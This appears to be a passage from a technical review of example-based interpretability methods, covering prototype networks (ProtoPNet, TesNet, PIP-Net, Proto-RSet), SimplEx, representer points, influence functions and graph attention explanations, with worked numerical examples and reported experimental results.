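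Like ProtoPNet, TesNet finally replaces each basis vector with the vector of a real image patch, and the replacements may not be exactly perpendicular. The rule, as Wang and colleagues write it, picks the patch vector with the highest inner product with the basis vector, which favours long vectors. For the basis vector (1, 0), it would choose (3, 3) over (2, 0), although (2, 0) points in the same direction as the basis vector.

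Across six sets of layers, TesNet's accuracy on CUB-200 ranged from 81.3% to 84.8%, compared with 77.2% to 80.8% for ProtoPNet. TesNet also beat the ordinary classifier with every set. The penalty for prototypes that aren't perpendicular contributed little to these results. Without it, TesNet still beat ProtoPNet in all six cases, and adding it changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.7 points. Pushing the different species' sets of vectors apart helped more, raising accuracy by up to 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues did not test whether people find perpendicular prototypes easier to understand.

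### Does this look like that?

A prototype explanation works only if the patches that the model treats as similar also look similar to people, and for the same reasons. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both this assumption and its converse.

In the first experiment, they added noise too faint for people to notice to a photograph, so that a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach better than its head. The predicted species stayed the same. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs. It worked for at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs with ResNet18 and 93.0% with ResNet34. Training the models on noisy images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for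 ResNet34.

Carefully designed noise is a worst case that users will rarely meet by accident. The second experiment is more worrying because it uses JPEG compression, which is very common. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training photographs of 100 species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. The models were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test photographs. They had evidently learned to use traces of compression that people can hardly see, yet the explanations still showed bird parts next to similar bird parts. A hospital that collects scans from several machines could have the same problem.

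Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, largely solved this problem. Accuracy on the original photographs rose to 76–78%, and the similarities became more stable. But people can apply this remedy only if they already suspect compression.

Two matching patches do not show which of their shared properties produced the match. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore measures how much different visual characteristics contribute to the match. These measurements exposed some misleading prototypes, whose pictures suggest the wrong reason for the match.

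The choice of pictures can also have surprisingly little effect on the predictions, so good accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT, a recent bird classifier, with patches from photographs of cars, and the accuracy of its best version fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%.

### PIP-Net: training patches to keep their prototype

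Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed *PIP-Net* to address the problem of a single prototype corresponding to several different things in the real world. Each channel of PIP-Net's last convolutional layer serves as a prototype (*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, 2024), so the model has no separate prototype vectors. At every position, the model converts the channels' values into shares that add up to one, so that a patch belongs mostly to one prototype.

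Before it learns any classes, PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered versions of the same image. It minimises −log(z′·z″), where z′ and z″ are a patch's shares across the prototypes in the two versions. With two prototypes, shares of (0.9, 0.1) in both versions give a loss of −log 0.82 ≈ 0.2, while (0.9, 0.1) in one and (0.1, 0.9) in the other give 1.7. Shares of (0.5, 0.5) in both versions give 0.7, so the loss is also lower when most of a patch's share goes to one prototype. A second loss makes the model use all the prototypes, since it could otherwise minimise the first loss by assigning every patch to the same one.

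This directly addresses the JPEG problem, provided that the alterations include compression. The researchers' choice of alterations determines which differences the model should ignore.

The score of class c is then

score = Σₖ w_ck sₖ

where sₖ is the highest share of prototype k anywhere in the image, and the weights w_ck are never negative. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which describes a PIP-Net with 768 prototypes for chest X-rays, notes that a prototype can therefore only add evidence for a class. If "striped wing" has a share of 0.9 and a weight of 4, it adds 3.6 points.

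PIP-Net thus returns to interpreting individual dimensions, treating channels as the units of meaning, as Network Dissection does. It also drops ProtoPNet's second stage, which replaces each prototype with the vector of a real patch. The pictures that illustrate a PIP-Net prototype are only the patches that activate it strongly, and people can misread such a selection.

PIP-Net has had mixed results. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often come across prototypes that lack a clear concept, and proposes adapting the prototypes to each user. PIP-Net is also meant to abstain when an image contains none of its prototypes. But when Baniecki and Biecek showed photographs of birds to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, the models accepted about 65% of the photographs as familiar.

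### Where the match comes from

ProtoPNet marks the matching region with a box on the photograph. To draw it, the method enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and encloses the 5% of pixels with the highest values. Some pixels are always in the top 5%, so a box appears even if the match is weak.

The box may also be in the wrong place. Each cell of the grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its vector depends on a much larger area. A value depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one layer of 3 by 3 filters and on 5 by 5 pixels after two, and the area grows faster each time the model reduces the resolution. In a deep classifier, the vector for a cell over the bird's head can contain information about its feet or the branch it sits on.

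Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, show that the similarity in the marked region often depends on parts of the image outside it. They propose measures of this dependence and a method for reducing it, and they apply the method to several existing models. PIP-Net's training does not by itself remove the problem, because its patches are also cells of a late convolutional layer.

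### Can people spot a wrong prediction?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on people who were not bird experts, with 50 participants in each study. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions as correct, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones.

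In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, with the species' names hidden, and had to choose the right one. For photographs that the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM's heatmaps, compared with 25% by chance. The prototypes were therefore informative, but less useful than the heatmaps in this test.

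*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for using finely graded ratings, which people give inconsistently, and for not showing participants the similarity values that the model uses. The first objection is fair, but participants who saw the values could have picked the species with the highest total without looking at the patches.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's similarities was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they found no significant agreement in either task. But this is weak evidence of a gap between human and model similarity, because their p-values are consistent with a comparison of only ten points, presumably the ten prototypes of a species. One of the two correlations had a magnitude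 of 0.52, which could well reflect real agreement that ten points are too few to confirm.

### Removing bad prototypes

Prototypes have a practical advantage over heatmaps because a user who finds a bad prototype can ask for its removal. Setting its weight to zero can reduce accuracy, while retraining takes time and may not remove it completely. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents Proto-RSet, which keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and computes in advance a set of final layers that work almost equally well.

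Let w* be the best weights for the final layer. Near them, the training loss is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how fast the loss rises in each direction. All weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around w*. Removing a prototype means keeping only the part of the ellipsoid where its weight is zero.

Suppose the loss is lowest when two prototypes both have a weight of 1, and changing the weights by d₁ and d₂ raises it by d₁² + 1.5d₁d₂ + d₂². Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 1, or by only 0.44 if the second weight also rises to 1.75. If the loss may rise by at most 0.5, the first prototype can be removed, but only if the second weight is increased. If no second weight kept the rise within the limit, Proto-RSet would report that the first prototype cannot be removed without losing accuracy.

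Donnelly and colleagues tested a method for removing unwanted prototypes on a bird classifier with a planted flaw. They added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 species, a different colour for each species, and the model learned prototypes for the squares. Thirty-one people without special training then removed every prototype that showed only a square, 81 on average. The computation took 2.1 minutes per person, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the model, took 93.7 minutes for the same removals. Accuracy with ProtoPDebug rose by 0.8 points on average but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4.

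The method makes corrections fast, but a person still has to recognise the bad prototypes. Someone could easily see coloured squares but would have missed the JPEG traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Donnelly and colleagues leave it to other extensions of ProtoPNet, which can be combined with theirs, to address whether patches that the model scores as similar also look similar to people.

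Duplicates are another reason to remove prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), Zhu, Fan and colleagues found that prototypes still usually concentrate on repetitive concepts. In a model for skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues judged 10 of the 21 prototypes to be either duplicates or focused on something other than the lesion. They removed nine of them, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet correctly predicted that removing the tenth would reduce accuracy, which fell to 57.9% when they removed it anyway. That prediction does not establish whether a doctor should accept a diagnosis that depends on such a prototype.

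## SimplEx: a vector as a mixture of stored examples

Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) presented SimplEx in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*. SimplEx is a post hoc method that rebuilds a vector from real examples, whereas ProtoPNet's similarities to its prototypes cannot rebuild a patch's vector. It applies the formula z = Σ pₖbₖ directly, and its basis vectors are those the model computes for a set of stored examples, called the corpus. The user chooses the corpus, which doesn't have to come from the training data, so a doctor can ask for an explanation in terms of patients they know. The coefficients, or weights, can't be negative and must add up to one.

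### Inside and outside the corpus

SimplEx mixes vectors rather than inputs because the model's last layer computes class scores as a linear function of the vector, so a mixture of vectors gets the same mixture of scores. Mixing inputs doesn't guarantee this, since the model's output for the average of two photographs need not be the average of its outputs for each. SimplEx requires a model with a linear last layer, which most classifiers have.

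Take photographs A = (4, 0) and B = (2, 2) from the first section, and add a photograph C at (0, 0). Suppose a class score is the first coordinate plus twice the second, which gives A a score of 4, B 6 and C 0. The possible mixtures fill the triangle between the three photographs. A new photograph at (2, 1) lies inside it:

(2, 1) = ¼×(4, 0) + ½×(2, 2) + ¼×(0, 0)

Its score is 4, and the same mixture of the three scores is also 4.

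A photograph at (4, 2) lies outside the triangle. The closest mixture is half A and half B, at (3, 1), which leaves a residual of (1, 1), of length 1.41. The photograph's true score is 8, but the mixture's score is 5. A photograph at (3, 1) would get the same weights, so users need to read the residual along with the weights. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the error in the output is at most the residual's length times a constant that depends on the last layer.

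SimplEx starts with equal weights and adjusts them step by step to shorten the residual. It calculates the weights from one unrestricted number per example, exponentiating each number and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are always positive and add up to one. An optional penalty pushes all but the K largest weights towards zero.

As with other large dictionaries, several sets of weights may produce the same mixture. Crabbé and colleagues show that the weights are unique if the examples' vectors are affinely independent, which is possible only when the corpus has at most one more example than the vectors have coordinates. In their main experiments the vectors had 50 coordinates and the corpora had 100 or 1,000 examples, so this guarantee did not apply.

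### Which features make an example match

SimplEx also estimates which input features, such as pixels or a patient's age, make each stored example relevant. It needs a baseline input for comparison, for which Crabbé and colleagues used a black image or an average patient. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x⁰ to a stored example xᶜ and adds up how far each feature i shifts the vector on the way:

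jᵢ = (xᵢᶜ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt

Here g is the encoder, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the example. The features' shifts add up to the difference between the example's vector and the baseline's. SimplEx then measures how far each shift points towards the new input's vector.

Suppose the baseline's vector is (0, 0), the new photograph's vector is (2, 1), and A has two features that shift its vector by (5, 1) and (−1, −1). The inner products of these shifts with (2, 1) are 11 and −3. Dividing by the squared length of (2, 1), which is 5, and multiplying by A's weight of ¼ gives contributions of 0.55 and −0.15. The first feature makes A a better match and the second makes it a worse one. If the mixture is exact, the contributions of all features of all examples add up to 1.

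To test these contributions, Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the most important pixels in a corpus of 500 handwritten digits and measured how much the residuals of 100 new digits grew. When few pixels were removed, the residuals grew significantly more than when Integrated Gradients, an established method, chose the pixels. The two methods were equivalent when many pixels were removed. But the contributions describe only the stored examples, so they don't show which pixels of the new image produced the match.

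### Digits and prostate cancer patients

Crabbé and colleagues measured the mixtures by R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always using the average. They used a corpus of 1,000 images for a digit classifier and one of 100 patients for a model that predicts death from prostate cancer. For both models, R² was close to 1 for the vectors and the outputs, and accuracy levelled off at about five examples per input. Averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate, and got worse as more neighbours were included, because irrelevant examples kept a substantial weight.

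These new inputs came from the same datasets as the corpora. To test whether the residual can help identify inputs from a different dataset, the researchers trained a risk model on American patients and mixed 100 American patients with 100 British ones, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. When they ranked all 200 from largest to smallest residual using an American corpus, the British patients tended to come first, more reliably than with nearest neighbours. In a similar test with letters among digits, the simpler methods did about as well as SimplEx.

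They also showed ten clinicians an explanation for a patient called Joe. His vector was a mixture of 66% Bill, who had died of the cancer, and 34% Max, who had survived. Nine clinicians agreed that it was important to know which features made patients similar or different, and six agreed that the values of the weights were important. The study recorded these opinions but did not test whether the explanation helped the clinicians judge a prediction.

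### Another corpus, another explanation

The explanation depends on the examples in the corpus. If the corpus contains only A and B, the best description of a photograph at (2, 0) is half A and half B, with a residual of length 1.41. Adding C to the corpus changes the best description to half A and half C, with no residual, even though the photograph and the model stay the same.

In a medical example from Crabbé and colleagues, the American risk model misclassified a British patient. They explained the patient's vector once using 1,000 American patients and once using 1,000 British patients. The American patients in the mixture were all very similar to the British patient, and the model had classified all of them correctly, so an American doctor would have trusted the prediction. In the British mixture, the model had misclassified the patient with the largest weight, which would have made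 a British doctor suspicious.

Both mixtures can describe the vector accurately. SimplEx doesn't use the patients' outcomes to compute the weights, so the warning comes from what the British doctor knows about the matching patient. Someone who put only correctly classified patients into the corpus would never see such a warning, however small the residual. Crabbé and colleagues argue that only the British corpus matters for a British patient, but they leave a rigorous way of choosing a corpus to future work. Four clinicians were in favour of being able to choose the corpus themselves, and five were against. Archetypal sparse autoencoders use the same reference points for every input, which makes explanations comparable but doesn't let users choose familiar examples.

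### Representer points: a sum over the training set

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a model's output as a sum over all its training examples. If f is the last-layer vector of a new input and fᵢ that of training example i, the score of class k is

scoreₖ = Σᵢ αᵢₖ (fᵢ·f), with αᵢₖ = −(1/2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢₖ

Here n is the number of training examples, Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and sᵢₖ is that example's score for class k. The formula holds if training penalised the squared size of the last layer's weights, with strength λ, and ended at a stationary point, where the slope of the whole objective is zero. For the weights wₖ of class k, this means

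(1/n) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢₖ) fᵢ + 2λwₖ = 0

Solving for wₖ gives wₖ = Σᵢ αᵢₖfᵢ, and multiplying by f gives the score. The training examples therefore serve as basis vectors for the class's weights, as the named concepts do in Interpretable Basis Decomposition, but this decomposition leaves no residual. It does not decompose the new input's vector f.

For the usual classification loss, αᵢₖ is the true label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, divided by 2λn. If 2λn = 2, a training photograph of a zebra with a predicted zebra probability of 0.8 has α = 0.1, and one of a horse with a predicted zebra probability of 0.3 has α = −0.15. If their inner products with a new photograph's vector are 20 and 10, the zebra photograph adds 2 to the new photograph's zebra score and the horse photograph subtracts 1.5. Examples that the model fits almost perfectly have α close to 0, so they add almost nothing.

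Negative terms can help explain mistakes. When a model mistook an antelope for a deer, many of the training images that counted most against "antelope" showed an antelope with another animal and were labeled as the other animal.

Many trained models don't meet the condition, so Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the original model's outputs. For a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10's small images, retraining took less than a minute, and the sum's predictions correlated with the model's at almost 1.

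Crabbé and colleagues got very poor results when they applied the formula to their corpora, with an R² of about −7 for the digits and −66 million for the cancer patients. This was not a fair test, because the formula requires the whole training set and a precise stationary point. The formula also divides the sum by 2λ, which multiplies any error by 5 for the digits (λ = 0.1) and by 50,000 for the patients (λ = 0.00001). This probably explains why the R² was so much worse for the patients.

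### Influence functions: what if an example had been missing?

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a technique from robust statistics to find the training examples most responsible for a prediction. It estimates how the loss on a test input would change if one example z had been missing from the N training examples:

change ≈ (1/N) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

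The gradients ∇L measure how the two losses change with each model parameter, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the average training loss.

A simple model always predicts the average of its 100 training values, which is 3. Its loss is half the squared error, so H = 1. The gradient is 3 − 13 = −10 for a training value of 13 and 3 − 5 = −2 for a test value of 5. The formula predicts that removing the 13 would raise the test loss by (−2)(−10)/100 = 0.2. Recomputing the average without it raises the loss by 0.207.

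The 2020 review by Liu and colleagues lists this work under example-wise interpretation. The explanation consists of examples, but it answers a causal question about training and doesn't supply a basis. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Their influences therefore also add up to zero, whatever the model predicts, so the influences can't be the parts of a prediction or a vector. A training example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero and therefore no influence, even if its vector is identical to the test input's. SimplEx could describe the input with that example alone. When Crabbé and colleagues rescaled the influences of the most helpful digits and used them as mixture weights, the reconstructions were poor, as one would expect.

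### How accurate are the estimates?

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of deep networks. *IMU* (2025), a paper on removing the effect of chosen data from a model, summarises an extensive study by Basu and colleagues, which found that influence estimates in deep networks often fail to predict the effect of retraining and depend heavily on details such as the network's width and depth.

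Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula describes a small step away from the finished model. In practice, people also add a term that keeps the parameters close to their old values. And if the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing. Bae and colleagues therefore compared the estimates with the parameters θ that minimise

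(change in the training predictions) − ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²

where θ* are the finished model's parameters and ε is the weight taken away from example z. This asks how the model would change if it had to do worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The table shows how strongly the influence estimates correlated with the actual changes in test loss for models trained on handwritten digits.

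| Model | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 examples per model, one at a time, so the low correlations are imprecise. The contrast with the last column is still clear. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but it doesn't measure what the model would have predicted if a photograph had never been in the training set.

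Part of the mismatch comes from randomness in retraining. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested a related method on a small regression model. The method's predictions were almost uncorrelated with results from single retrained models, because random differences between runs hid the effect of one example. The effect became visible in averages over many runs.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removed this source of error by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. It then computed the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each example's weight, working backwards through every training step. When a random 1% of CIFAR-10 was left out, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.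 So the original causal question can be answered accurately for a single training run. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are removed, requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and takes three to five times as much computation as training for every test input.

Even an accurate estimate of influence may not identify the examples a person would expect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For test items that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. The share reached 86% for patterns such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a simple keyword search found every time. For facts,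 it was at most 35%.

Some of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues used approximations of the influence formula, so the same sentences might rank differently under MAGIC's exact derivatives.

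## Graph attention networks: a node as a weighted mixture of its neighbours

A graph attention network (GAT) is a graph neural network that computes each node's vector as a mixture of examples, which are the node's neighbours. SimplEx instead fits a mixture of examples to a vector that a model has already computed. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced the GAT in *Graph Attention Networks* and tested it on Cora and other networks, where it matched or beat the best earlier results.

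### From scores to a new vector

One layer updates node i in three steps. It scores each neighbour j, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds up the neighbours' vectors with these weights:

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a·[Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ])

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Whⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the node's current vector, W is a learned matrix that transforms every vector, and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. A learned vector, a, turns the joined vectors into a score. LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by 0.2, and σ is a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Both sums include the node itself.

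Suppose paper P has links to papers A, B and C, and a = (0, 1, 1, 0). The score is then LeakyReLU applied to the sum of P's second coordinate, which is −1, and the other paper's first coordinate.

| Paper | Transformed vector | Sum | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P itself | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.197 |
| A | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.534 |
| B | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.197 |
| C | (−4, −6) | −5 | −1 | 0.072 |

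The weighted sum is (1.17, −0.24). If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, P's new vector is (1.17, 0).

### In what sense the neighbours are a basis

Before σ, the sum has the form z = Σ pₖbₖ, with no residual. The basis vectors are the transformed vectors of real nodes, and the coefficients are non-negative and add up to one, as in SimplEx. Other weights could produce the same sum, since there are four vectors in two dimensions, but the model used these. However, every node has its own basis, so a weight of 0.5 in one paper's sum and a weight of 0.5 in another's apply to different basis vectors.

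A node's weight also differs from its contribution to the sum. C has the smallest weight, but its vector is long, so it contributes (−0.29, −0.43), more than B does. Without C, the other weights would rise and the new vector would be (1.58, 0.21). C makes the second coordinate negative, and σ then sets it to zero, so the new vector doesn't show how far below zero it was.

Most GATs also have several attention heads, each with its own W and a. A layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, or averages them if it is the last layer. If one head gives A a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average of 0.5 is not the coefficient of any vector, because the two heads multiply different vectors.

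A second layer causes a further problem, because it mixes vectors that are already mixtures. Suppose 70% of A's vector after the first layer comes from paper D, which has no link to P. If P gives A a weight of 0.53 in the second layer, about 37% of P's mixture comes from D (ignoring σ), but a list of P's neighbours and their weights would leave D out.

Veličković and colleagues suggest that analysing the attention weights might help with interpretability, as it did in machine translation. Liu, Feng and Hu go further and present attention scores as a way to find which parts of the input a model used.

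### The dispute over attention in text models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words matter to a text model's output. Their main model computes a vector for each word that also depends on the surrounding words, then mixes these vectors using attention weights. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would change the output. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

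Jain and Wallace also searched for different weights that would leave the prediction the same. For one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction barely changed.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only possible one.

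"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes first checking whether a model needs attention at all. Giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score for detecting diabetes in hospital records from 0.775 to 0.706, but lowered the score for one set of news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention weights can hardly explain a model's success on a task like the second, which it performs almost as well without them.

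Next, they gave the original model's attention weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, the simple model scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. They also trained a rival model to make similar predictions to the original's with different attention weights, and the simple model scored only 0.503 with those. But on another medical task, the rival's weights worked as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931). The experiment shows that attention weights often contain useful information about which words matter for a task, but it doesn't show how much the original model's prediction depended on each word.

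The difference between Jain and Wallace's two encoders is the most relevant result for graphs. In the first layer of a GAT, each vector describes one node, just as each vector in the simpler encoder describes one word. From the second layer on, each vector also contains information from other nodes, so we should expect the attention weights to be a less reliable measure of each node's importance.

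### The same ranking for every node

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) found a limitation specific to graphs in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* The vector a has one half for the node being updated and one for the neighbour, so the score is

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a₁·Whᵢ + a₂·Whⱼ)

The first term is the same for all of a node's neighbours, and LeakyReLU never changes the order of two numbers. The ranking of the neighbours therefore depends only on a₂·Whⱼ. In the example, A ranks above B for every node that has links to both. The node being updated affects only how unequal the weights are. A's weight is 2.7 times B's for P, whose first term is −1, but only 1.2 times B's for a node whose first term is −3.

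A high weight for A may therefore mean that A ranks highly everywhere, rather than that it is especially relevant to P. Each head has a single ranking, which can differ from those of other heads.

To show that this matters, Brody and colleagues built a lookup task. Some nodes have a letter and a number, others have only a letter, and every node of the second kind has links to all nodes of the first kind. The model must find the number that goes with each letter. A GAT with one head couldn't even fit the training data, and one with eight heads fitted them but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2, their corrected version, solved the task perfectly with one head and 100 letters. It applies a after LeakyReLU instead of before:

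eᵢⱼ = a·LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ ‖ hⱼ])

The gains varied on real data. With one head, the score for predicting protein functions rose from 70.8 to 77.2, but accuracy on a large citation network rose only from 71.6% to 71.8%. A graph convolutional network, which has no learned attention weights, reached 71.7% on the same citation network. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's first check, attention weights are therefore a poor source of explanations for predictions on the citation network.

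### Following the weights through the layers

In an early comparison, attention weights identified the links behind a prediction less accurately than a dedicated explanation method did. *GNNExplainer* (2019) describes the method, which searches for a small subgraph that preserves a model's prediction as well as possible. The researchers tested it on artificial networks in which a node's class depended on a planted pattern, such as a house of five nodes or a three-by-three grid. They compared it with alternatives that included each link's attention weight, averaged over the layers. GNNExplainer identified the pattern's links 17.1% more accurately than the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% more accurately for the grids.

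But the attention weights came from a separately trained GAT, so the methods explained different models. *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) illustrates that dedicated methods also differ on which links matter, so a mismatch with any one of them is weak evidence against attention.

Averaging is also a poor way to combine the layers. In the last layer, only links that lead directly to a node affect its vector, but the average for a more distant link still includes that link's last-layer weight. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) corrects this with GAtt, a method that follows every path from a link to the node, multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results.

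In their example, node 40 has a link to node 27 in a two-layer GAT. The link has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. In the first layer it has a weight of 0.9, but that information must then pass through node 27's weight for itself, which is 0.25. The link's score is

0.25 + 0.9×0.25 = 0.475

The plain average of the link's two weights would be 0.575.

To test the scores, Shin and colleagues took 100 nodes from each of seven real networks, weakened one link at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. With two-layer GATs, this drop had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.88 with the GAtt score, compared with 0.08 to 0.37 for averaged weights. Multiplying along the paths and summing over them both improved the results in three-layer GATs on Cora, where the correlation was 0.86 with the full method, 0.64 without the multiplication and 0.69 with an average instead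 of a sum.

With GATv2, however, the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.27. The scores still identified links whose weakening changed the predicted class, with an AUC of 0.96 on Cora. Shin and colleagues leave the effect of different attention designs to future work.

They weakened a link by setting its score to zero before converting the scores to weights. This may be part of the problem, because it lowers the weight only if the score was positive. In the example of paper P, it would raise C's weight from 0.07 to 0.17.

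They also repeated the test with planted answers, this time explaining the same three-layer model with every method. The table gives the AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. In the infection network, the right answer is the path from an infected node.

| Model and network | GAtt | Averaged weights | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, houses | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| GAT, infection | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
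| GATv2, houses | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| GATv2, infection | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

Much of the earlier case against attention in graphs therefore applies to averaging it. One other dedicated method did better than GAtt on the houses, with an AUC of 0.99 for both models, but much worse on the infections. GAtt still uses only the weights and ignores the vectors they multiply, so it would give a neighbour like C too low a score.

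### ProtGNN: comparing a graph with prototype graphs

Neighbours can serve as examples only for a node in a larger network. To classify a whole graph, such as a molecule, *ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapts ProtoPNet's approach. A graph neural network turns the molecule into one vector, which the model compares with five prototypes per class. The model uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula and its clustering and separation losses, and also penalises pairs of prototypes from the same class whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.3. As in ProtoPNet, the model does not reconstruct the vector from the prototypes.

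Every 50 rounds of training after the first 100, ProtGNN replaces each prototype with the vector of a similar subgraph from a training graph of the same class. ProtoPNet could check all 49 patches of a photograph, but a molecule with 18 atoms has 262,144 subsets of atoms. ProtGNN therefore looks for the subgraph with Monte Carlo tree search, which removes atoms step by step and favours the removals that have led to the most similar subgraphs so far.

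The basic model compares the whole molecule with a prototype that is only a fragment. If the vectors are sums over atoms, a large molecule can contain the exact fragment and still have a vector far from the prototype's. An extended version, ProtGNN+, first selects the part of the molecule that best matches each prototype, which also shows the user where the match is.

For molecules that cause mutations, the prototypes included NO₂ groups and carbon rings, the same structures that Xuanyuan and colleagues had matched to single units. ProtGNN was about as accurate as ordinary graph networks on average, but on a dataset of tweets it raised the accuracy of one type of network from 66.2% to 75.2% and lowered that of a GAT from 69.6% to 64.8%. The results for mutagenic molecules are very imprecise because the dataset has 188 molecules and each test set has about 19.

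### Do the prototypes matter to the prediction?

Zhang and colleagues call their explanations always faithful because the model uses the similarities to make its prediction. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger claim that the prototypes explain how the model recognises a class in general. They hid the prototypes that a model weighted most heavily for a class and checked whether its predictions changed. By this test, the prototypes of ProtGNN and a similar model, PGIB, were not faithful explanations of their classes. One possible reason is that a model can still recognise a class from its remaining prototypes.

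Liu, Ma and colleagues' own model, GraphOracle, collects subgraphs by random walks from the best-connected nodes. It describes each graph by its similarities to these subgraphs, and layers of weights turn the similarities into class scores. They report that it passes the masking test and trains up to 12.76 times faster. They read each weight in the last layer as the importance of one subgraph to one class. This reading is exact if only one layer follows the similarities. With more layers, each input to the last one mixes similarities to many subgraphs.

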